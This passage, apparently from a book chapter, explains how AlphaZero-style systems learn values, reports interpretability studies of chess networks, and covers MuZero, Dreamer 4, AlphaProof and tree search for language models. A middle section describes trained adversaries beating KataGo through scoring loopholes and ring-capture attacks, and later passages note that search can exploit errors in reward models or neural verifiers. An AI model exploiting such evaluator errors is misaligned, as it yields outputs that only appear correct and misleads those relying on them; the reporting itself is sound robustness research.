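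The proof does not cover the shaped search, because that search adds only the last shaping term on each path. A consistent version would add the terms for every move on the path and subtract Φ of the leaf from the leaf's value, since the shaping terms after the leaf add up to −Φ of the leaf. Everything would cancel except −Φ of the root, and the search would choose the same moves as it would without shaping. Adding only the last term steers the search towards moves that improve the potential, and the policy learns this preference from the visit counts, so the term acts as a hint about good play that can be wrong.

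Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) ran a larger test in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they trained programs by policy gradient, without tree search, and compared potential-based shaping with a plain win/loss reward in four training runs each. After 24 hours the shaped programs led by 150 Elo points on average, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best unshaped run was ahead of two of the four shaped ones.

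Straka and colleagues trained their final program on roughly ten times as much play, using only wins and losses as reward. It ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Games lasted about 730 turns on average, far longer than a chess game, so a single result at the end can be enough even in long games. But the program also had easier games to start with, because a random player almost never captures the enemy base at full distance. Training began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, and the researchers moved them further apart as the program improved.

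## What the trained network values, and where it is wrong

AlphaZero's only reward in chess training is the result of the game, but the trained network gives higher values to positions with extra material, a safe king or active pieces. It learns these preferences during value training because, for example, players with an extra knight usually win.

The network learns its values from its training games, so it can be badly wrong about positions those games rarely reached. Researchers have found such errors in programs that play far better than any human.

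### How material and king safety gained value

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained a chess network for a million steps and saved copies of it along the way. To find out what each copy's value output depended on, they fitted a formula that predicts v from features that people understand:

predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a feature of the position, such as how many more knights one side has than the other. Fitting the formula sets the weights w and the constant b, and tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. Tomašev and colleagues had estimated piece values in their chess variants by fitting the same kind of formula to game results. McGrath and colleagues fitted it to the network's output, so their weights describe what the network had learned.

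The first analysis used only the differences in piece counts. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the conventional values, in which a knight or bishop is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

Because of the tanh, extra material raises v less and less as a player's lead grows. If a pawn had a weight of 0.3, a lead of one knight would give v = tanh(0.9) = 0.72, and a lead of one queen would give tanh(2.7) = 0.99. A second extra queen would add less than 0.01. The network values material only as far as it improves the expected result. This fits Tomašev and colleagues' observation that AlphaZero sometimes captured its own queen in positions it was already winning.

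McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six broader features from the 2016 version of Stockfish: material, king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), threats, space and imbalance. They put the features on a common scale to make their weights comparable. Material began to help predict v at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Space began to help late and kept a low weight, and imbalance made almost no difference.

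Kramnik, who worked on the study, reached a similar picture by looking at 100 games from each pairing of the saved copies before he saw any of the measurements. In his view, the 16,000-step copy lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces, while the 32,000-step copy was sound on material. The 64,000-step copy beat its predecessor mainly because it judged king safety better, and the 128,000-step copy was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended, and won with the extra pieces.

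The network probably learns the value of material first because an extra queen helps even a weak player, while an exposed king does little harm against an opponent who cannot attack it. King safety starts to predict results only once the program attacks well, and the network then has to learn this feature from the program's own games.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

The formula shows which features go along with v, but not whether the network calculates them. McGrath and colleagues tested this with *concept probing*. Each of the network's 20 main layers encodes the position as 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple linear formula fitted to predict a human concept, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, from one layer's activations. The researchers trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They measured success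 by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. As a further check, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the network's raw input. If a probe does much better on a middle layer than on the input, the earlier layers have made the concept easier to extract.

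Early in training, probes could predict almost nothing of Stockfish's total evaluation from the network's activations. Their predictions improved after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards they reached an r² above 0.75 at the tenth layer. Probes predicted other concepts, including threats, best from the early layers and less well from later ones, which suggests that the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps. They never predicted several concepts about pawn structure well, but this may be because they could use only a small part of the activations.

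McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing finds only correlations. A probe for king safety may be detecting something that accompanies it, and a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

It also finds only the concepts that researchers think to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human chess knowledge might lack. They showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players are a small sample, and solving selected positions is easier than using an idea in a game. Still, the result suggests that the network's values reflect some knowledge of chess that strong players lacked.

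### Preferences that did not last

Some early preferences disappeared during training. In McGrath and colleagues' network, all 20 first moves had roughly equal priors for the first 25,000 training steps. Within about 10,000 more steps, the network had adopted the king's pawn opening, the most common first move in recorded human chess. After the usual reply, it briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn as White's second move, then switched to developing a knight, as most human players do.

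AlphaGo Zero went through similar changes in Go, from greedy capturing to a grasp of territory and influence. Silver and colleagues report that by 70 hours of training it played balanced games with several battles at once, including one that White won by half a point. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was an early invasion that is also common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a new variation.

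AlphaGo Zero probably learned ladders late because a ladder can cross the whole board, and its outcome may depend on a single stone in the far corner. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so connecting the two ends takes many layers. KataGo's designer avoided the problem by marking in the network's input the stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

New game results revised these preferences. In McGrath and colleagues' run, self-play switched to the newest network every 1,000 steps, and training used only the latest million positions, so the results of weak early games soon dropped out of the data. A sequence that won against a beginner lost value if it stopped winning against stronger copies of the program.

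When two moves lead to nearly the same result, chance events in training can decide which one AlphaZero strongly prefers. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main replies that chess theory considers about equally good. After a million training steps, two runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the older reply, a pawn move, 89% and 86%.

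AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed them down. Human players instead began almost all recorded games before 1800 with the king's pawn, and added other first moves over the following centuries.

### Calculation inside the network

McGrath and colleagues found signs that the network calculates some future moves itself when it values a position, rather than only recognising familiar patterns and leaving all calculation to the search. Their probes could detect from the network's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they became more accurate in later layers. Training encourages this calculation because the network has to predict how a search will divide its visits, and it can do that better if it works out some of the consequences itself.

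The best evidence of calculation comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and is still among the strongest chess engines. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and that versions with this design beat Stockfish in elite computer tournaments.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied an earlier Leela network without its search. The network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned from games that a previous Leela network had played with search. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each had a single winning line of at least three moves, starting with the player's first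 move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

In the first test, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer worked as well. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy. If the network's choice depends on the information on that square, the probability of the correct move should fall. Replacing the activations on the square where the *third* move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares was less than a third as big.

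In the second test, Jenner and colleagues examined how that information reaches the first move. One attention head, a component in the network's twelfth layer, often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They blocked this by setting the number that controls the transfer to zero. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, changing this one had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

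Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together the tests are good evidence that the network calculates ahead in these puzzles, because in two of them the researchers changed the network's workings and observed the effect. The tests do not show how often the network calculates ahead in ordinary positions, since the researchers picked puzzles likely to need calculation.

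In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to read. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. So the network can take more than one continuation into account, which is a step towards the search that AlphaZero runs outside the network.

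### Safe moves in place of winning ones

The network can calculate the right move and still not choose it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They fed the activations after each layer directly to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities, skipping the remaining layers, to see which move the network preferred at each stage.

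In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the network was calculating ahead in these puzzles too. The correct move usually began a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, however, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the policy chose.

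Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety, because its later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

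Nobody rewarded Leela for playing safely. It presumably came to prefer safe moves because they tended to do well in the training games, just as it came to value material. People disagree about whether such a preference counts as a goal, but it clearly affects which move Leela chooses, sometimes against evidence that the network itself has computed. The preference looks more harmful in puzzles than it usually is, because people select puzzles for their surprising winning moves. It may well help in ordinary games.

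The training method would have corrected the error if these positions had come up in training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never came up, so the network applied a pattern that worked in the positions it was trained on.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar error in a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed an apparently irrelevant white pawn near White's king, the mate's probability rose to 91.7%. Blocking only the network's internal signal for that pawn had almost the same effect. The researchers conclude that the network overrated its defensive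 position and became less sensitive to the immediate win. This analysis covers a single position, so it does not show how common the cause is.

Search would correct this mistake almost at once by trying the mate. Search also recovers the forgotten solutions that Sandmann and colleagues describe, but it needs more simulations than it would with the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

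### Beating superhuman Go programs

Search helps much less when the value estimates are wrong along a whole line of play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo by training an opponent to exploit it. Their adversary learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, so it could learn which positions led KataGo into mistakes. It had no access to KataGo's weights and could only place stones or pass.

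The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo used, stones that are certain to die still count if nobody has captured them. The adversary left hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

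Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary against this patched version. The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger until the adversary can capture it, and losing the ring loses the game. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, more than enough to beat the best human players.

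More search made the unpatched network lose less often, but the improvement was slow. The adversary won 97% of games when the network used 4,096 simulations per move, and still won 72% when it used 10 million. Search averages the network's evaluations of many positions, which cannot cancel an error that the network makes in nearly every position before the capture.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. This is strong evidence that it wins by exploiting a particular error, because a player stronger than KataGo would beat the amateurs too. Human experts have also learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

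AlphaZero's own method has the same kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a replica of AlphaZero for Go. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

Self-play gives little protection against such errors because the same network plays both sides. Suppose it evaluates a threatened ring of White stones as safe. It then neither defends the ring as White nor attacks it as Black. White often wins, and the result appears to confirm the false estimate. An opponent that evaluated the ring differently would have captured the stones and produced the games needed to correct the value.

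### Why the repairs did not hold

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness from a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which beat the repaired networks with larger, differently shaped rings. Another new adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing.

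For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary. After its last round of training, KataGo won most games against every earlier adversary, but it still often lost to adversaries trained after that.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
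|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

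The separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it attacked. The defences made deep searches harder to beat, but the value estimates improved mainly for the shapes that KataGo had trained on. The new rings look almost the same as the old ones to a human player, and a beginner who has heard of the trick can defend against all of them.

The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble with a ring that spans much of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program that used a transformer instead, and ring attacks beat it as well. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since a program that always plays an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots is unlikely to explore such positions.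 They did not test this directly.

### Why Nim is hard to learn

False values also come from sources other than rare positions. Nim is a children's game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis reported in *Impartial Games* (2022) that AlphaZero-style programs can learn Nim with a few small heaps, but progress slows dramatically as the game gets larger.

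A simple rule determines who wins under perfect play. With the heap sizes written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of 1s and wins otherwise. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two 1s in every column, so the player to move loses. If the last heap had 7 counters instead, or 111, the last column would have three 1s and the player to move would win.

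This makes it hard for a network to find anything that partly predicts the result. In chess, a player who can see only half the board can still make a reasonable guess about who is winning by counting the visible pieces. Now suppose a Nim position has heaps of between 0 and 7 counters, all sizes equally likely, and one heap is hidden. Whatever the other heaps contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes makes the position lost, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning. No simple feature predicts the result the way material does in chess, and the network has to get the whole rule right before its values become useful.

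Game results help the network little at first. When both sides play almost at random, a theoretically won Nim position with many counters is won about as often as a lost one, so the value targets are close to random. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only one of the 12 legal moves keeps the win. If the network rates all 12 resulting positions about equally, the search has no basis for preferring that move, and the policy learns very little from the search's visit counts.

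In a small game, the search can reach the end and replace the estimates with true results, and training then spreads correct values back to earlier positions. With more heaps, the end is too far away for the search to reach early in a game. Chomp, which Kong and colleagues' program also failed to master on larger boards, is, like Nim, an *impartial* game, in which both players always have the same moves available. Square Chomp boards are easy because a player can mirror the opponent's moves. A similar strategy works in Nim with two heaps, where the player keeps the heaps equal, but not with three or more.

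## Planning when the rules are not given

AlphaZero's evaluation of a position can be badly wrong, but its prediction of which position a move leads to is always right, because exact code for the rules computes it. Most tasks outside board games don't come with such code. A robot has no program that returns the exact result of pushing a cup, and a video game player sees only the screen.

DeepMind's MuZero learns its own model of the game and searches with it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that a neural network does everything inside MuZero's search tree that AlphaZero uses the rules for.

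### How MuZero works

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations, such as the last board positions or screen images, into a large array of numbers, the hidden state.
- The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and returns a prior for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

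The search runs h once, on the real situation. Each simulation then moves down the tree as in AlphaZero. At the leaf, it runs g once to get the new hidden state and f once to evaluate that state.

Training starts from a recorded position and applies g to the next five actions that the program really took. At each step k, it compares the network's predictions with what happened k steps later in the recorded game:

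loss = sum over k of [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ] + c‖θ‖²

MuZero trains its reward prediction to match the reward the game returned, and its policy to match the share of the search's visits that each action received. In board games, it trains its value prediction to match the final result. Atari games can last 30 minutes and award points along the way, so for them MuZero uses the n-step target, with the search's value as the estimate of what follows those n steps.

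This loss has no term for reconstructing the board or the screen. If a moving background in a video game never affects the score, the hidden state can leave it out. The numbers in the hidden state need not correspond to squares or pieces, as long as the predicted rewards, values and policies are accurate.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it became slightly stronger, although its network had 16 main blocks instead of AlphaZero's 20. It also played 57 Atari games, where its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. R2D2, the best earlier program, had reached a median of 1,921% without a model and with nearly twice as much play. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the games.

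### When reward is a prediction

Even an untrained AlphaZero would find the checkmate in the queen endgame, because its search uses the rules of chess to score it. An untrained MuZero wouldn't, because its dynamics function turns the move into another array of numbers and its prediction function gives that array an arbitrary value. MuZero recognises a checkmate in its search only after training on games that ended in one.

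MuZero checks the real game's rules for legal moves only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves, though it soon learns to give them very low prior probabilities because they never occur in its games. It can also search past the end of a game, so the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there.

In Atari, the value of an action includes the points collected on the way. Suppose a simulation takes two actions, with predicted rewards of 10 and 0, and reaches a leaf with a predicted value of 200. MuZero discounts later rewards by 0.997 per step, so the first action receives

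10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 200 = 208.8

The network produces all three inputs. Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, so the search rescales each Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. If these are 150 and 250, a Q of 208.8 becomes 0.588.

A search that relies on predicted rewards can favor an action because the model overestimates it. Suppose all 18 Atari actions are worth 100, and the model predicts this correctly for 17 of them but predicts 150 for the last, which the agent has seldom tried. The search will give that action most of its visits. In AlphaZero, a long enough search reaches finished games and their true results, but in MuZero a longer search only makes more predictions with the same faulty model. The error is exposed when the agent takes the action in the real game and gets 100, and training can then correct the prediction.

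*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model predicted values poorly for policies that differed from the one that had collected the training data, which limited how much planning could improve the policy. The priors partly make up for this by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate, whereas in AlphaZero they only save time.

### How much planning contributes

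In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched parts of MuZero's search on and off in eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks. They scaled the scores so that a network with random weights got 0% and full MuZero got 100%. In the weakest version, the training targets came from looking one step ahead, and the agent chose its actions from the priors.

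| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore comes from better training targets and experience. After training, the network's priors alone do almost as well as search in six of the eight tasks. The exceptions are Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gain from search also suggests that search matters in Go.

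Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. More simulations helped up to a point, but too many made the agents worse in several tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, many times what most had trained with, the median score fell 4.7 points below that of full MuZero.

The learned model caused only part of the trouble. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real simulator, scores typically rose by only about 2 points. They then replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the priors. Scores collapsed, even with the real simulator. The likely reason is that value estimates are least accurate for actions the agent almost never takes. A search that considers all actions equally keeps finding such estimates and chooses the ones that are too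 high.

### Training inside a learned world

Dreamer, another line of agents with learned models, practices inside its model and doesn't search a tree before each action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

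Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting an item. The researchers labelled these rewards from events in the recordings. In the last stage, the agent acts inside the predicted video, and its reward model scores what it does. A separate output learns the value, the discounted sum of these predicted rewards.

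During this stage, play in the real game does not correct the model's wrong reward predictions, so the training method has to limit these errors in advance. Hafner and colleagues penalise the policy for departing from its imitation of the human players. They also train the video predictions on ordinary stretches of play, without the extra recordings they selected because a player completed a task. Including those recordings would make success more common in the imagined world than in the game.

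Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real one-hour games, each in a new random world. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Some other agents had found diamonds before, but they had practised in the real game.

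The learned values mainly reflect rewards in the near future. The discount is 0.997 per step, and there are 20 steps a second, so a reward 50 seconds away is weighted at about 5% and one 20 minutes away at practically zero. During the test, a fixed sequence of task instructions leads the agent from one item to the next, providing the long-term direction that the learned values cannot.

People who tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the world the model predicts could complete 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

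### AlphaProof: exact rules outside games

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematics something close to the rules of chess, because a small trusted program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which treats Lean as its environment. The state is the list of statements still to prove, with the facts available for proving them. An action is a *tactic*, a line of text that tells Lean to carry out a proof step. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the exact new state.

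The reward is −1 for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a statement into parts that all need proof, only the longest branch counts. If the parts need 3 and 7 tactics, the return after the split is −7. If they need 5 each, the return is −5, although the total is 10 in both cases. The rule therefore favours splits into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates a value V, the negative of the number of steps left. The search uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule with

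Q = γ^(−V − 1)

where γ is a number below 1 and V counts the tactic itself as one of the steps. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that completes the proof would have a Q of 1, one that leaves five more steps 0.59, and one that leaves 20 more steps 0.12. Where a statement has split into parts, the search prefers to work on the part that looks hardest. This resembles chess, in which White has to reckon with Black's strongest reply.

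The number of possible tactics has no limit, so the program cannot list them as AlphaZero lists legal moves. It samples a few from the network at each state, and more at states that the search visits often. It has no opponent to wait for, so it never commits to a move and instead grows one search tree until the tree contains a full proof or the computing budget runs out.

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 proof steps written by people. Reinforcement learning then required a supply of problems, because a theorem prover cannot generate its own by playing against itself. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a wrong translation is still a precise statement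 that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The system prioritized new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, which kept the difficulty close to its current ability, much as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

AlphaProof trains its policy on the tactics in the proofs it finds, while AlphaZero trains its policy on the share of search visits each move received. AlphaProof's value target is the number of steps remaining in the proof. Training excludes failed attempts, so the value function learns how long successful proofs are but sees no examples of lines that fail to reach a proof. AlphaZero's value function does learn from failure, because its training includes lost games.

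When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof trains further on that problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them. The table shows the shares it solved of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
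|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added only about 11 points, but practice on variants solved many problems that search alone did not. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU days.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. The two it didn't solve were in combinatorics. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution, far more than the contestants had.

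### Why language models seldom train this way

Language models are now the most common kind of AI agent, but tree search is not the standard way to train them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried it while developing its reasoning model R1 and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it failed. Its researchers split answers into smaller parts, used a value model to help search for good answers, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. The search could improve answers from a finished model, but unlike in AlphaZero, repeating the search and training did not keep improving the model.

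One difficulty is the number of possible actions. A language model chooses each token from a list of around 100,000, so there are about 10 billion ways to write two tokens. A typical chess position has 1,225 ways to play one move by each side. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations per node, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews the project's history, notes that this can leave the model stuck with answers that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

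Estimating value is harder. Anyone looking at a chessboard can see that a knight has been lost, but one wrong sign in a half-finished maths solution can ruin everything that follows while the text still looks much like a correct solution. DeepSeek found it very difficult to train a value model for such partial answers, and without one the search has no reliable estimates to average.

A language model can predict exactly what text results from adding a word, but it can't exactly predict things outside the text, such as whether the answer is right, whether a program will run, or how a customer will reply. Lean checks exactly whether each of AlphaProof's steps is valid, but most tasks have no comparable checker.

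DeepSeek instead trained R1 with policy gradients, using simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. This makes credit assignment harder, as Dwarkesh Patel explains when introducing *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo. He notes that such training has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while tree search suggests a better action at every move. That contrast is fair for Go, but the suggested moves are only as good as the value estimates behind them.

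Several projects have tried to get the benefits of tree search with less compute. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds the search into training and treats 256 tokens as one move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves deep. In its tests of other lengths, longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. *ReST-RL* (2025) trains a value model on the results of its own searches, then uses that model to guide the search when answering. Each value model is paired with the policy that produced its training data because its estimates, like AlphaZero's v, depend on who is playing.

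*TreeRL* (2025) branches an answer at intermediate steps and gives each step credit according to the endings it leads to. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 81.7% of a standard set of maths problems and 28% of the much harder ones from a 2024 US competition. Two simplified versions of the credit rule scored on average 1.3 and 1.9 points lower across six tests, so the details of the rule matter only a little. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also combines tree search with policy gradients.

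Searching with a finished model has worked better. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. The comparison favors search, though, because the baseline is a single answer built from the most probable token at each step, while the searches typically run 16 to 128 simulations. In open-ended writing, where no program can check the result, search adds little. With a poor reward model, more search can make answers worse, because it finds texts that the reward model scores too highly.

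Search can also work on whole answers, which avoids having to value unfinished ones. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a 2026 system that searches for better proofs by an evolutionary method and uses a trained verifier to score them. With it, the company's M3 model scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a better result than AlphaProof's silver. But the verifier is a neural network, so it could accept a flawed proof that exploits one of its errors, whereas Lean would reject it.

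## Whether AlphaZero has reward as its goal

AlphaZero's search scores finished games exactly, using the rules of chess, and scores every other position with the network's learned value v. Researchers who agree on how this works disagree about whether it makes reward AlphaZero's goal.

People who disagree about whether AlphaZero has reward as its goal are partly arguing about different claims. One is that reward shaped AlphaZero, because training adjusted the network's weights to fit the results of games. Another is that AlphaZero's behaviour tends to get high reward. The most contested is that AlphaZero's planning aims at reward, so that the program would stop playing to win if winning were no longer rewarded.

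Everyone in the dispute accepts that reward shaped AlphaZero. It also earns a high reward in most games, although an opponent trained to exploit a Go replica of it won most of their games. Neither its training nor its success settles what its planning aims at, because a program could be shaped entirely by reward, and earn a lot of it, while choosing its moves by some other criterion that correlates with reward in ordinary games.

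Teaching material tends to treat these claims as one. Marlos Machado, in lecture slides for a 2025 course at the University of Alberta, describes AlphaZero as estimating and optimising the expected outcome. The network estimates the outcome, and the search optimises it by picking moves for which the estimate is high.

### Turner's case against

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, has argued since 2022 that trained agents generally do not have reward as their goal. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a person is a reward optimiser about pizza if they would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

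Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the act, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. Those computations concern rubbish, and nothing in the procedure requires the robot to compute anything about the button. If the robot later learns that the button exists, pressing it would serve none of the purposes the robot acquired in training. The robot might even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

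Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something desirable. If the reward button were called an "updater", few would assume that a clever robot must want it. In 2025 he conceded that the argument is weaker for language models, which have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

One objection is that training keeps whatever scores well, so it must produce agents that seek the score. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people organise their lives around that. Selection also favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. In chess, a score of +1 and a checkmated opponent occur together, so results alone cannot show which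 one a program's planning aims at.

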